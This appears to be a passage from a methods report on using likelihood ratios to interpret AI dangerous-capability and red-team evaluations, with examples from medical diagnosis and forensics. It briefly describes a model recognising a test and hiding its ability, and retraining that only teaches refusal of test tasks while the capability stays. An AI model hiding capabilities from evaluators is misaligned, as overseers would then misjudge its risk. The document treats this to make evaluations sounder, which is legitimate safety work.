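Selection can distort an LR even within one population. Begg and colleagues warn that estimates of sensitivity and specificity can be seriously biased if researchers include only the patients whose disease status they verified. The same could happen if an AI developer followed up its positive results more thoroughly than its negative ones. In the earlier table of 10,000 deployments, LR+ was 8. If the assessor followed all 1,700 positives but only a random tenth of the 8,300 negatives, the data would contain 800 harmful and 900 harmless positives, and 20 harmful and 810 harmless negatives. Sensitivity would appear to be 98%, specificity 47% and LR+ only 1.9. The risk after a positive result would still be 47%, because the assessor followed every positive. An assessor who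 knew the fraction of negatives followed could correct the LR by counting each followed negative ten times.

### Capability now and harm later

Asking whether a model already has a dangerous capability resembles diagnosis, because the capability exists before the test and helps produce the score. If one set of models has a higher proportion of capable models than another, and the capable models are otherwise alike, label shift describes the difference well and the LR for capability can stay constant. But if a developer runs the full evaluation only on models that score well on a short version of the same test, those models are a selected group, much like the hospital's patients. The LR from an unselected group would be wrong for them.

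A constant LR for capability also requires capable models to be similar across settings. *An ontological analysis of medical Bayesian indicators of performance* traces the corresponding medical assumption to Ledley and Lusted, early advocates of Bayesian diagnosis, who thought that sensitivity and specificity depended on the disease and not on the population. According to the paper, this is false because most tests divide a continuous trait into positive and negative, and a disease can be more severe in one population than in another. AI capabilities also vary by degree. A test will miss a larger share of capable models in a group that barely meets the definition, just as a glaucoma test misses more cases when the disease is at an early stage.

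Asking whether harm will follow resembles prognosis, because the capability comes before the harm. If more powerful models enter the market while attackers, defences and safeguards stay the same, it is more natural to assume that the risk at each score stays constant than that the likelihood ratio does. That assumption fails if, for example, the number of attackers grows, because the same score then corresponds to more harm.

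Capability evaluation only partly resembles prognosis, because a score measures capability imperfectly and does not itself cause harm. Van Amsterdam gives a similar example, in which a doctor predicts lung cancer from yellow fingers. Smoking causes both, so sensitivity, specificity and the risk given yellow fingers can all change when the share of smokers changes. Capability corresponds to smoking in the previous section's capability-to-harm calculation, where the LR+ for harm and the risk after a positive result both changed with the share of capable models. The more accurately a test measures the relevant capability, the less the risk at each score changes with that share.

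An assessor can split the inference into two steps, first from the test result to capability and then from capability to harm. In the earlier calculation, the LR+ for capability and the two rates of harm stayed constant, but the LR+ for harm did not. When 10% of models are capable, a positive result raises the probability of capability to 50%, so averaging the two rates of harm gives the correct risk of 1.1%. The same steps give the correct risk for any other share of capable models, but a fixed LR for harm or a fixed risk at that score would not.

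This method is more demanding because the assessor needs to know the share of capable models in the new setting and the rates of harm there for models with and without the capability. The assessor also has to assume that the score gives no further information about harm once the capability is known. But a reviewer can challenge each of these claims separately, whereas a constant LR for harm would hide them all.

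### When people act on the score

As the capability-to-harm example showed, a useful test can look worse when developers respond to a positive result with safeguards. In the original population, 20% of units test positive. If developers add safeguards to all of these units and cut their risk from 18% to 6%, the base rate falls from 5.2% to 2.8%, and LR+ falls from 4.0 to 2.2. Neither LR+ nor the risk after a positive result stays constant.

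| Response to a positive result | Risk after a positive result | Risk after a negative result | Base rate | LR+ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 18% | 2% | 5.2% | 4.0 |
| Moderate safeguards | 6% | 2% | 2.8% | 2.2 |
| Strong safeguards | 2% | 2% | 2.0% | 1.0 |
| Very strong safeguards | 1% | 2% | 1.8% | 0.55 |

With strong safeguards the test appears worthless, and with very strong ones a positive result appears to indicate lower risk. A developer who trusted these figures might stop adding safeguards after positive results, and the risk would return to 18%. This error can occur under either causal direction. In van Amsterdam's framework, neither the LR nor the risk at a given score need carry over between settings if the setting affects the outcome other than through the score. This happens, for example, when two developers respond differently to the same score.

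The assessor therefore has to specify whether the ratio is for harm with safeguards or without them. If every model that tests positive gets safeguards, the records contain no such models without them. The risk without safeguards then has to come from another source, such as data from before the policy began or an estimate of how much harm the safeguards prevent. Whether a model needs safeguards depends on the risk without them. Once they are in place, the decision to release the model depends on the risk with them.

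Safeguards around a deployed model do not change whether the underlying model has a capability, so this problem affects an LR for capability less. Retraining, however, changes the model itself. If a developer responds to a positive result by removing the capability, the score and the capability fall together and the LR can stay the same. But the developer might only have taught the model to refuse the test's tasks, leaving an ability that a determined user could still bring out. If this lowered the test's sensitivity in the capability example from 90% to 60%, with specificity still at 90%, LR− would rise from 0.11 to 0.44. A negative result should then cut the odds of a dangerous capability by a little more than half, but an assessor using the old ratio would divide them by nine.

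## Estimating the ratio from evaluation results

Once an assessor has fixed the definitions and has reason to expect a constant ratio, they still have to estimate it from data. The most direct way is to run the test on reference models whose capabilities are known and count the results.

### Counting reference models

Suppose 8 of 10 reference models with the capability test positive, as do 9 of 90 without it. LR+ is 0.8 / 0.1, or 8, as in the earlier table of 10,000 deployments, but an estimate from only 100 models is much less precise.

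An LR is a ratio of two proportions from separate groups, so statisticians usually calculate its uncertainty on a logarithmic scale. The standard error of the natural logarithm of LR+ is

SE = √(1/8 − 1/10 + 1/9 − 1/90) = √0.125 ≈ 0.354

where 8 and 9 are the positives in each group and 10 and 90 are the group sizes. For a 95% interval, the assessor multiplies and divides the ratio by e^(1.96 × 0.354), which is 2. The interval therefore runs from 4 to 16. At a base rate of 10%, this means that the risk after a positive result could be anywhere from 31% to 64%.

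Most of this uncertainty comes from the models without the capability, even though there are nine times as many of them. They contribute 0.1 of the 0.125 under the root, because only nine of them tested positive. Testing four times as many of them, with the same share positive, would narrow the interval to between 5.2 and 12.4, while testing four times as many capable models would barely change it. LR− is 0.22, with an interval from 0.06 to 0.77. Nearly all of its uncertainty comes from the capable models, because the test missed only two of them. An assessor who wants to rely on negative results therefore needs a larger number of capable reference models.

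The same counting works for tests with more than two results. *Validity of forensic cartridge-case comparisons* calculates a separate LR for each decision a firearms examiner can reach, including "inconclusive". If 1 of the 10 capable models and 27 of the 90 others gave inconclusive results, an inconclusive result would have an LR of 0.1 / 0.3, or 0.33, and would be evidence against the capability. A developer might also run two candidate tests on the same reference models to see which has the better ratio. The results would then be paired, and treating them as separate samples would misstate the uncertainty of the comparison. *Compbdt*, a program for comparing diagnostic tests, handles paired results using the logarithms of the ratios.

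An assessor who wants the LR of an exact score could fit a logistic regression, which predicts the odds of the capability from the score. Those odds depend on the mix of reference models, here 10 with the capability and 90 without, so the assessor has to divide them by 1/9 to get an LR. A score at which the regression gives even odds has an LR of 9. Tabassi, Tang and Zhu warn in *Repeatability and Reproducibility of Forensic Likelihood Ratio Methods* (2018) that logistic regression can give different ratios when the relative sizes of the two groups change, even with scores from the same database.

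### Zero counts

If none of the 90 models without the capability tested positive, LR+ would be infinite. Taken literally, this would mean that a single positive result proves a model has the capability, however unlikely that was beforehand. In *The Trojan Horse of ‘Impossibility’*, Kotsoglou and Biedermann (2026) criticise forensic conclusions of this kind, in which an examiner judges that no alternative explanation could have produced the observations. They object that a 2025 international standard for interpreting forensic evidence formalises this position. Zero false positives among 90 models are still compatible with a true false-positive rate of up to 3.3% (one-sided 95% bound).

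A common remedy for a zero count is to add 0.5 to each of the four counts. With 8 of 10 and 0 of 90 testing positive, LR+ becomes (8.5 / 11) / (0.5 / 91), or about 141, with an interval from 9 to about 2,300. The lower end is more informative than the estimate, which depends heavily on the arbitrary 0.5. *Quantifying evidence toward pathogenicity for rare phenotypes*, a genetics paper, calls the correction "inherently conservative" because it moves the ratio towards 1. But if no model in either group tested positive, the corrected LR+ would be (0.5 / 11) / (0.5 / 91), or 8.3, which looks like evidence but arises only because the groups differ in size. The interval, from 0.2 to about 400, at least shows how uncertain that estimate is.

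*The Performance of In Silico Prediction Tools for Variant Curation*, also from genetics, had no false positives in 37% of its tests. For those tests, the paper calculated the true specificity at which a sample of the same size would contain no false positives half the time, then drew thousands of simulated samples to obtain an interval. For a sample of 90 models, that specificity is 99.2%.

Finding no missed detections is more dangerous, because the estimated LR− is then zero, which would mean that a negative result proves safety. If all 10 capable models tested positive, the true sensitivity could still be as low as 74%. Assuming a specificity of 90%, LR− could then be as high as 0.29.

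### Related models and uncertain labels

The standard error above treats the 100 models as independent, but many AI models are versions of one another. In the worst case, the models would come in groups of four near-copies that always gave the same result. The assessor would have only as much information as 25 independent models provide, so the standard error would double and the interval for LR+ would widen to between 2 and 32.

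Medical researchers face the same problem when each patient contributes several observations. *Comparison of Multimodal Large Language Models and Oral and Maxillofacial Radiologists* calculated its intervals from 5,000 simulated samples, drawing whole patients instead of single observations. An assessor could likewise draw whole model families, but this works poorly if the ten capable models come from only two or three families.

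To use these counts, the assessor must also know which models have the capability. This is hard to establish because, as Shah and colleagues note, capability thresholds can be fairly abstract. Test results are also only a lower bound on what a model can do, as *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) notes, so labels of "capable" are more reliable than labels of "not capable".

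Suppose that 5 of the 90 models labelled incapable actually had the capability, and that 4 of those 5 tested positive. With the labels corrected, 12 of 15 capable models and 5 of 85 others test positive, so LR+ is 13.6 instead of 8. The wrong labels make a good test look worse here, but they could also make a poor test look better, for example if the assessor had labelled the models using a similar test with the same blind spots.

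### When a test finds nothing harmful

Developers often have no set of reference models, only one new model and a long list of prompts, none of which produced a harmful output. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, a preprint from July 2026 by Bandana Kaur of APIsec Research Labs, calculates how much evidence such a clean result provides. Its formula compares two per-trial harm rates, where a per-trial harm rate is the chance that one prompt produces a harmful output. The higher rate, p_u, represents elevated risk and the lower rate, p_s, acceptable risk. For n independent prompts,

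LR of a clean result = [(1 − p_u) / (1 − p_s)]^n

Take 520 prompts, the size of a widely used public benchmark called AdvBench, and rates of 0.001 and 0.0005. A model with the higher rate would produce no harmful output 59% of the time and a model with the lower rate 77% of the time. Dividing one by the other gives 0.77, so a clean result reduces the odds of the higher rate by less than a quarter. If exactly one prompt produced a harmful output, the ratio would be

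(p_u / p_s) × [(1 − p_u) / (1 − p_s)]^(n − 1) ≈ 1.54

Like any LR, these ratios do not depend on the prior odds, but they depend heavily on the two rates. The next table shows this for 520 prompts and a starting probability of 10%, with the lower rate always half the higher one.

| Higher rate | LR, no harmful output | LR, one harmful output | Probability of higher rate after no harmful output | Probability of higher rate after one harmful output |
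|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.07 | 0.15 | 0.8% | 1.6% |
| 0.5% | 0.27 | 0.54 | 2.9% | 5.7% |
| 0.1% | 0.77 | 1.54 | 7.9% | 14.6% |
| 0.01% | 0.97 | 1.95 | 9.8% | 17.8% |
| 0.001% | 0.997 | 1.99 | 10.0% | 18.1% |

The same clean result is strong evidence against a rate of 1% and almost no evidence against a rate of 0.001%. The rate can also change whether one harmful output is evidence of risk or of safety. At a rate of 1%, an assessor would expect about five harmful outputs in 520 prompts, so seeing only one favours the lower rate. Kaur describes a clean result at this rate as carrying 1.4 times the evidence of one harmful output, but both results are evidence of safety.

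The ratio also depends on the gap between the two rates. If the higher rate is 0.1% and the acceptable rate is 0.01% instead of 0.05%, the ratio is 0.63 for the clean result and 6.3 for one harmful output. But the ratio for the clean result cannot fall below 0.59, even if an acceptable model never produces a harmful output, because a model with the higher rate passes 59% of the time.

These rates depend partly on the model but also, as Kaur points out, on how testers elicit outputs, what they count as harmful and which threat they have in mind. A stricter judge that flags borderline answers raises the rate even if the model hasn't changed. An assessor who applies a ratio of 0.07 from one evaluation to another therefore also assumes that 1% and 0.5% are still the right rates to compare. For a harm where one success in 10,000 attempts would be a serious concern, the right ratio for the same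 520 prompts is 0.97.

A developer who doesn't want to choose two rates can report an upper bound instead. With no harmful outputs in 520 prompts, the 95% upper confidence bound on the harm rate is 0.57%, or about 1 in 174. This bound does not determine how much to change the odds, and it applies only to prompts like those in the test. Kaur compared AdvBench and another benchmark with 9,089 real user queries and found the benchmark prompts about three times as similar to each other as to the queries. But the queries came from ordinary use, so the comparison does not show how closely the benchmarks resemble real attacks.

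### How many prompts are enough

Rearranging the formula gives the number of clean prompts needed to change the odds by a chosen factor. This number is roughly the natural logarithm of that factor divided by the difference between the two rates. Kaur gives these sample sizes, again assuming the lower rate is half the higher one.

| Effect of a clean result | Higher rate 1% | 0.1% | 0.01% | 0.001% |
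|---|---|---|---|---|
| Odds of the higher rate halve | 138 | 1,386 | 13,862 | 138,629 |
| Odds fall tenfold | 458 | 4,602 | 46,049 | 460,514 |
| Odds fall a hundredfold | 915 | 9,204 | 92,097 | 921,028 |

The largest of the eight test suites in the preprint has 2,100 prompts, which is more than enough to change the odds tenfold at a rate of 1% but not at 0.1%. Kaur uses 100,000 independent trials as an illustrative limit on what is feasible, and even that many would not halve the odds at a rate of 0.001%. For harms this rare, the preprint argues that developers should look for other kinds of evidence instead of building larger benchmarks. How much the odds must change to support a decision depends partly on the consequences of error, which are discussed in the section "Reporting the ratio and using it in a decision".

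These figures require independent prompts, but benchmark authors often write many variations on a few templates, so the results overlap as they did in DeepMind's situational-awareness tests. A standard correction divides the number of prompts by

1 + (m − 1)ρ

where m is the average number of prompts in a group and ρ is the correlation between results within a group. With groups of 25 and a correlation of 0.1, this comes to 3.4, so 520 prompts count as about 153. At rates of 1% and 0.5%, the ratio for a clean result then weakens from 0.07 to 0.46.

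Kaur calls this correction a rough approximation and recommends a beta-binomial model, which allows the harm rate to vary between groups. With the same groups and correlation, this model gives a ratio of about 0.28. The rough correction therefore overstates how much clustering weakens the evidence in this example, but ignoring the clustering would make the evidence look about four times as strong as it is.

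Published results sometimes omit the data needed for such adjustments. Kaur cites Anthropic's 2023 model card for Claude 2, which reported that 4 of 328 prompts led to a response worse than a standard refusal. The testers sampled five responses to each prompt, and for one of the four prompts, about half of the responses were this bad. The reported counts are enough to estimate the share of prompts that can lead to such a response (95% interval 0.33% to 3.09%), but the card does not give the share of responses that are harmful, which is closer to what users experience.

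### Detection rates and positive controls

A skilled tester who adapts to a model's answers may learn more from one attempt than a fixed list learns from thousands of prompts. Kaur extends the formula to such tests by replacing the two harm rates with two detection rates. The first, q1, is the chance that the procedure elicits harm from a model that poses elevated risk, and q0 is the chance that it does so from an acceptable model. They correspond to sensitivity and one minus specificity, so for one run,

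LR if the run finds harm = q1 / q0

LR if the run finds no harm = (1 − q1) / (1 − q0)

If q1 is 0.9 and q0 is 0.1, finding no harm has a likelihood ratio of 0.11. A fixed benchmark comparing harmful-response rates of 0.1% and 0.05% would need about 4,400 prompts without a harmful response to reach the same ratio. If q0 is 0.85 instead, finding no harm has a ratio of 0.67, and finding harm has a ratio of only 1.06, because the procedure elicits harm from almost every model. Readers can't distinguish these two procedures if developers report only how often attacks succeed.

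To estimate q1, the tester needs a positive control, a reference model known to have the capability. Kaur writes that laboratories routinely build such models but almost never report how often their tests detect them. Suppose a tester runs the full procedure 20 times against a control and detects the capability 18 times. The estimate of q1 is 0.9, but its 95% interval is 0.68 to 0.99. If q0 is 0.1, the ratio for a run that finds no harm could be from 0.01 to 0.35.

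Twenty runs against one control also provide little evidence about other capable models. A procedure might always detect 90% of capable models but never detect the other 10%, perhaps because they respond only to an unusual style of prompt. A capable model would then have a 10% chance of passing five runs with no harm found, compared with 59% for an acceptable model. The ratio would be 0.17, which is no better than the 0.11 from a single run. Kaur's formula would instead use the average detection rate of 0.9 and give (0.1 / 0.9)^5, or about 0.00002, which would nearly rule out the capability. Using a different tester for each run does not solve this, because the model is the same every time. Several controls that differ from one another would be more useful than many runs against one.

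A control that behaves differently from the target also gives a misleading rate. If the target recognises the test and hides its ability, the detection rate measured on the control is too high for the target. The section "Checking whether the scores still mean the same" covers this problem.

Estimating q0 is harder because testers can rarely be sure that a model is acceptable. They can be more confident about very weak models. *Safety Cases* (2024) gives the example of GPT-2, which is unlikely to cause a catastrophe. But a procedure that never flags GPT-2 as dangerous may still raise false alarms about a much stronger model that falls just short of the threshold. Developers need to classify that stronger model correctly, but its true status is the hardest to establish because later tools or modifications could make it dangerous.

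The value of q0 matters less when the test finds no harm. With q1 at 0.9, lowering q0 from 0.1 to 0.01 changes the ratio for a clean run only from 0.11 to 0.10 but raises the ratio for finding harm from 9 to 90. When no estimate of q0 is available for a clean run, Kaur suggests using an upper bound, which understates the evidence of safety. For example, if the tester can say only that q0 is below 0.5, the ratio is at most 0.2.

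### Testing whether a capability is absent

Developers who use a significance test don't need to specify a rate for acceptable models. Bukkapatnam and Karuturi propose such a test in *When Can We Conclude a Dangerous Capability is Absent?* (International Conference on Machine Learning, 2026). The evaluator sets one safety threshold, p0, for how often a model may succeed at a dangerous task, then checks whether the observed number of successes is low enough to conclude that the true rate is below p0. They apply their methods to published evaluations and find that several widely cited reports of absent capabilities used too few trials for the thresholds their policy claims implied.

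With a threshold of 0.1%, an evaluator needs 2,995 independent trials with no successes to conclude, at the usual 5% level, that a model's success rate is below the threshold. A model exactly at the threshold would have a 5% chance of passing this test, and a model with half that rate would have a 22% chance. The LR for these two rates is 0.05 / 0.22, which is also about 0.22. Passing therefore reduces the odds of the higher rate by a factor of about 4.5, not the 20 that the 5% level might suggest. The test would also fail 78% of models with the lower rate. To pass more of them, an evaluator would have to allow a few successes and run many more trials.

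The significance test limits how often an evaluator will wrongly declare a capability absent, regardless of prior beliefs, but it does not give a number that converts a base rate into a risk. The paper's sequential method combines the two approaches by updating a likelihood ratio after each trial and stopping once the evidence is strong enough in either direction. According to Bukkapatnam and Karuturi, this takes up to 40% fewer trials on average when the capability is truly absent. However, the sequential method requires a second rate to compare with p0, an assumption that the simpler test avoids.

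The paper also corrects for testing several capabilities at once, since each additional test adds a chance of false reassurance. Under its simplest correction, an evaluator who tests five capabilities and wants an overall error rate of 5% must test each at 1%. At a threshold of 0.1%, this raises the number of clean trials needed for each capability from 2,995 to 4,603.

### The forensic dispute over uncertainty

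Forensic scientists have argued for years about whether an expert should report a likelihood ratio, and their reasons apply well to AI evaluators. A common argument in favour is that reporting one divides the work sensibly, because the expert reports how probable the findings are under each explanation and leaves the rest to the court. *Providing a Forensic Expert Opinion on the “Degree of Force”* explains that prior odds depend on everything in a case except the expert's own evidence, so assessing them would take experts outside their field. Similarly, an AI evaluator may know how often a test detects a capability but have no special knowledge of how many people would misuse it.

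A mathematical argument for the ratio goes back to the statistician I. J. Good. In *Likelihood Ratio as Weight of Forensic Evidence*, Aitken, Nordgaard and colleagues (2018) assume that the value of evidence depends only on its probability under each of two hypotheses. Combining the evidence with an irrelevant event, such as a fair coin landing heads, halves both probabilities but should not change the value. In the example of 100 models, a positive result has probabilities of 0.8 and 0.1, and a positive result together with heads has probabilities of 0.4 and 0.05. The difference falls from 0.7 to 0.35, but the ratio stays at 8. Any measure that stays the same for every irrelevant event must be a function of the ratio.

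*Do evaluative statements in facial identification overstate the strength of the evidence?* suggests that words are a poor substitute for numerical likelihood ratios (LRs). For one pair of faces, most examiners reported "strong support" for the view that both showed the same person, but the calculated LR was about 27. A widely used European scale typically associates that phrase with LRs from 10,000 to 1,000,000. According to *Current state*, a review of DNA evidence, the European guideline requires experts to give a number, while guidance in the United Kingdom allows words in appropriate circumstances.

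Aitken and colleagues were replying to Lund and Iyer, two statisticians at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). In *Likelihood Ratio as Weight of Forensic Evidence* (2017), Lund and Iyer had argued that Bayes' rule describes how people should update their own beliefs using their own likelihood ratio, but gives a juror no reason to adopt an expert's ratio, which reflects choices the juror might not share. They concluded that an expert who reports a ratio should show how much it would change under other reasonable assumptions. Good established that the ratio is the right form for the value of evidence, but his argument does not resolve this objection because it takes the two probabilities as given.

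Lund and Iyer also show that prior beliefs can enter the ratio itself. A hypothesis such as "the defendant is guilty" usually covers several scenarios, and the probability of the evidence under it is an average over those scenarios, weighted by their plausibility. The same is true of "this model is dangerous". Suppose a dangerous model could have a harm rate of either 1% or 0.01%, while an acceptable model has a rate of 0.005%. A clean result on 520 prompts has a probability of 0.5% at the highest rate, 95% at the middle one and 97% at the lowest. Two assessors who agree on how likely the model is to be dangerous could still get different ratios from this result. An assessor who thinks that 90% of dangerous models have the 1% rate gets a ratio of 0.10, while one who thinks only 10% do gets 0.88.

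Some supporters of the ratio are just as demanding about data. Morrison (2022), in *Advancing a paradigm shift in evaluation of forensic evidence*, calls the likelihood-ratio framework logically correct and lists the Royal Statistical Society among its backers. But he objects to ratios based on an expert's judgment alone, and wants forensic scientists to test their methods under the conditions of the case. At a NIST workshop summarised by Koch (2025), in *Communicating Forensic Findings*, the statistician Hal Stern said that ratios already work well for DNA from a single person, where scientists understand the biology and have the data, but are harder to apply to patterns such as fingerprints. AI evaluation is closer to fingerprints, because no established theory explains how a capability produces a test score.

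Lund and Iyer propose calculating the ratio under a series of assumptions, from strict to loose, and reporting the range at each level. They illustrate this with glass fragments from a broken window and from a suspect, where several statistical models fit the data and tests of fit cannot single one out. The same approach works for a clean result on 520 prompts. In the next table, the lower rate is half the higher one, and "clustered" means groups of 25 prompts with a correlation of up to 0.1, modelled with a beta-binomial distribution.

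| Assumptions | LR of a clean result |
|---|---|
| Higher rate is 1%, prompts independent | 0.07 |
| Higher rate is 1%, prompts independent or clustered | 0.07 to 0.28 |
| Higher rate is between 0.1% and 1%, prompts independent or clustered | 0.07 to 0.88 |
| Higher rate is between 0.001% and 1%, prompts independent or clustered | 0.07 to just under 1 |

A developer who reported only the first row would claim a fourteenfold reduction in the odds, while the last row is compatible with almost no reduction. The developer can narrow the range by measuring how strongly results agree within each group of prompts. But the harm rate that would make a model dangerous has to come from an analysis of who might misuse it and how often they could try.

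## Checking whether the mix of tested models has changed

A likelihood ratio estimated from 100 reference models describes those 100 models. If the set consists of a few very dangerous models and many weak ones, almost any test will separate the two groups, and the ratio will look excellent. The same test may do much worse on new models that all lie close to the danger threshold. An evaluator who wants to reuse a ratio therefore has to compare the mix of models in the reference set with the mix of new models, as well as comparing their base rates.

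### Why borderline cases matter

In medicine, the spectrum effect is a change in a test's sensitivity, specificity and LR because the tested population has a different mix of severe, borderline and clear cases. It arises when a yes-or-no status is defined by a cutoff on a continuous trait. Usher-Smith, Sharp and Griffin (2016), in *The spectrum effect in tests for risk prediction, screening, and diagnosis*, use the example of diabetes, defined as a true fasting glucose of at least 7.0 mmol/L. A measurement error of 0.3 mmol/L doesn't change the diagnosis of someone whose true value is 5 or 12, but it can put someone at 6.9 above the cutoff.

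The test makes more mistakes when more people are near the line. If the whole population's glucose rises, the number of people near the line and the base rate both change, even though the test is the same.

The mix can also change without such a shift. Usher-Smith and colleagues imagine a pregnancy test evaluated at an antenatal clinic, where the women are either clearly pregnant patients or friends and relatives who very probably are not pregnant. The test would look more accurate there than in the wider community, which includes women in the first weeks of pregnancy.

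### Brenner and Gefeller's model

Brenner and Gefeller (1997), in *Variation of sensitivity, specificity, likelihood ratios and predictive values with disease prevalence*, put the effect into a simple model. Each unit has a true trait X, which follows a bell-shaped (normal) distribution with mean μ and a standard deviation of 1. The test measures

Z = X + error

where the error is also normal, with a mean of zero and here a standard deviation of 0.25. A unit has the condition if X is above zero and tests positive if Z is above zero, so

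LR+ = P(Z > 0 | X > 0) / P(Z > 0 | X < 0)

Only μ varies between populations. As it rises from −2 to 2, the base rate rises from 2.3% to 97.7% and LR+ falls from 108.4 to 5.6. The other figures below follow from the same assumptions.

| μ | Base rate | Sensitivity | Specificity | LR+ | LR− |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 2.3% | 82.4% | 99.2% | 108.4 | 0.18 |
| −1 | 15.9% | 87.1% | 96.7% | 26.4 | 0.13 |
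| 0 | 50% | 92.2% | 92.2% | 11.8 | 0.085 |
| 1 | 84.1% | 96.7% | 87.1% | 7.5 | 0.038 |
| 2 | 97.7% | 99.2% | 82.4% | 5.6 | 0.009 |

LR+ falls because the false-positive rate grows by a much larger factor than sensitivity does. When μ is −2, most units without the condition lie far below the cut, and fewer than 1 in 100 test positive. When μ is 2, the few units still below the cut are mostly just below it, and almost 18 in 100 test positive, a 23-fold increase. Sensitivity also rises, because more of the units with the condition lie well above the cut, but only from 82% to 99%.

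LR− falls because the test misses 18% of the units with the condition in the first population and less than 1% in the last, so a negative result becomes much stronger evidence that the condition is absent.

Applying a likelihood ratio from one end of the table to a population at the other end would give a seriously wrong estimate of risk. In the population with a base rate of 2.3%, the true risk after a positive result is 72%. An assessor who knew that base rate but used the LR+ of 5.6 from the other end of the table would report a risk of 12%.

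The risk at an exact score changes much less than the LR here. For a unit that scores exactly zero, the risk is 31% when μ is −2 and 69% when μ is 2, although the base rate rises from almost 0% to almost 100%. The LR of that score falls from about 20 to about 0.05, so the same score is evidence for the condition in one population and against it in the other. Measurement error is so small that the score alone nearly settles a unit's status, so the base rate adds little. This counts against assuming a constant LR for a capability merely because the capability produces the score. If "capable" means being above a cut on the same trait that the test measures, the risk at each exact score may be the better quantity to carry over between populations.

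### The same base rate with different ratios

Usher-Smith and colleagues ran similar simulations with the cut-off at 7. When they moved the mean of the trait, both likelihood ratios changed about tenfold, while sensitivity and specificity varied by about 30%.

They then gave the distribution two separate humps, so that fewer people lay near the cutoff. With a base rate of 20%, the single bell curve gave a sensitivity of 85% and a specificity of 95%, for an LR+ of 17. The two humps gave 98% and 99%, for an LR+ of 98. A likelihood ratio measured in one group may therefore not apply to another, even if their base rates match.

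A two-humped distribution can arise when researchers recruit sick and healthy people from different places. Usher-Smith and colleagues describe a hypothetical doctor considering a new test for bacterial infection in patients with coughs and colds, about 10% of whom have a bacterial infection. The first report the doctor finds compared 40 infected patients from a hospital ear, nose and throat clinic with 60 people from its orthopaedic clinic. Sensitivity and specificity were both 97%, so a positive result would mean a 78% chance of infection for the doctor's patients. In the second report, on the general population, sensitivity was 72% and specificity was 92%, which lowers that chance to 50%.

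The two reports differ even more over negative results. The first implies that 0.3% of patients with a negative result are infected and the second implies 3.3%, ten times as many. A doctor can accept missing some throat infections. But for an AI developer, a negative result may be the main reason for releasing a model without safeguards, and a reference set of obvious cases would make that result look far more reassuring than it is.

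### Two medical tests

Likelihood ratios also differ between real subgroups. In *Limitations of sensitivity, specificity, likelihood ratio, and Bayes' theorem*, Moons, van Es and colleagues (1997) studied an exercise test in 295 patients with suspected coronary artery disease, 207 of whom had it. LR+ ranged from 3.8 to 17.0 across subgroups. According to Usher-Smith and colleagues, it was 3.8 for patients with a systolic blood pressure above 140 mm Hg and 17.0 for the rest. If patients had a 50% chance of disease before the test, a positive result would raise it to 79% in the first group and 94% in the second.

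Some of that range may be due to chance. Only 88 patients were free of the disease, so a ratio of 17 is based on about three false positives at most. The results for men and women also show why a test shouldn't be judged by its sensitivity alone. Sensitivity was 64% in men and 30% in women, but specificity was 89% in men and 97% in women. LR+ was therefore about 6 for men and 10 for women, so a positive result was stronger evidence of disease in women, even though the test missed a larger share of their cases.

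*A methodological framework to distinguish spectrum effects from spectrum biases* (Elie and Coste, 2008) compares the cervical smear test in two settings. Of the 1,781 women in the data, 1,320 had come for routine screening and 461 had been referred because of an earlier abnormal smear. All had a colposcopy (an examination of the cervix), with a biopsy if it showed anything abnormal.

| Setting | Base rate | LR+, routine reading | LR+, blind reading |
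|---|---|---|---|
| Screening | 5% | 12.3 | 9.0 |
| Referral clinic | 62% | 2.3 | 3.9 |

The direction agrees with Brenner and Gefeller's model, but the last column shows that the mix of patients was not the only cause. In routine practice the pathologists knew each woman's history, which presumably made them readier to see disease when they expected it. When pathologists read the same smears without that information, the gap between the settings shrank from more than fivefold to 2.3-fold. After adjustment for age, human papillomavirus infection and other characteristics, the setting no longer had a clear effect on the ratios from blind reading. Knowing that an AI output came from a powerful new model could sway graders in the same way, so evaluators should hide which model produced it.

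### Evidence from thousands of studies

Individual examples could be unusual, so medical researchers have also looked for the pattern across many tests. In 2013, one group reanalysed 23 meta-analyses, each of a different test, covering 416 studies in total. The group checked whether each test's sensitivity or specificity changed with the base rate from study to study. It left out case–control studies, in which researchers choose how many sick and healthy people to include and so set the base rate themselves.

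Base rate had a statistically significant association with sensitivity or specificity for 8 of the 23 tests. In all eight, specificity was lower where the base rate was higher, and in two of them sensitivity was also higher. Across all the tests, specificity fell by 0.1 to 0.5 percentage points for each percentage-point rise in base rate. The effect could be large. For a CT scan used to detect blood clots in the lungs, LR+ was 25.4 at a base rate of 25% and 2.35 at a base rate of 82%.

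The lack of a significant association for the other 15 tests is weak evidence of stability, because each meta-analysis contained only 10 to 39 studies. A much larger analysis in 2023 covered 6,909 studies from 552 meta-analyses. The researchers divided the studies within each meta-analysis into four groups by base rate. The odds that a test detected a true case were 1.47 times as high in the group with the highest base rates as in the group with the lowest, and the odds that it cleared a healthy person were 0.47 times as high.

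For example, if a test had a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 90% in the lowest group, the two odds ratios would change these to about 85% and 81% in the highest group. LR+ would fall from 8 to 4.5, while LR− would improve slightly, from 0.22 to 0.18. Both changes are in the direction the model predicts but much smaller than the largest changes it predicts, partly because most medical tests are not used in populations with base rates as far apart as 2.3% and 97.7%.

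Neither analysis shows that the base rate itself changes accuracy, or that the mix of patients explains the whole pattern. In *Sensitivity and specificity do vary with disease prevalence*, Leeflang, Bossuyt and Irwig list several other mechanisms, including the expectations of the people reading the results, the exclusion of hard-to-classify patients, and errors in the reference standard used to decide who has the disease.

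Reference errors matter in AI evaluation because labels of "not capable" are unreliable, as the previous section explained. Suppose a test has a true sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 90%, and the reference method misses one capable model in ten, regardless of the test result. At a base rate of 10%, 100 of 1,000 models are capable. The group labelled incapable then contains 900 incapable models and 10 capable ones, and 98 of these 910 test positive. LR+ appears to be 7.4 instead of 8. At a base rate of 50%, the group contains 500 incapable models and 50 capable ones, 90 of these 550 test positive, and LR+ appears to be 4.9. The apparent ratio falls as the base rate rises, although the true ratio is 8 in both cases.

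### When the ratio does carry over

Some medical writers still treat sensitivity and specificity as constant. The tutorial *Foundational Statistical Principles in Medical Research* calls them "inherently stable" for practical purposes, but acknowledges that study design and population factors may make them vary with the base rate. Despite the spectrum effect, a likelihood ratio can in principle be carried over to a new setting if the mix of cases within each outcome group is similar and the test performs equally well on each kind of case in both settings.

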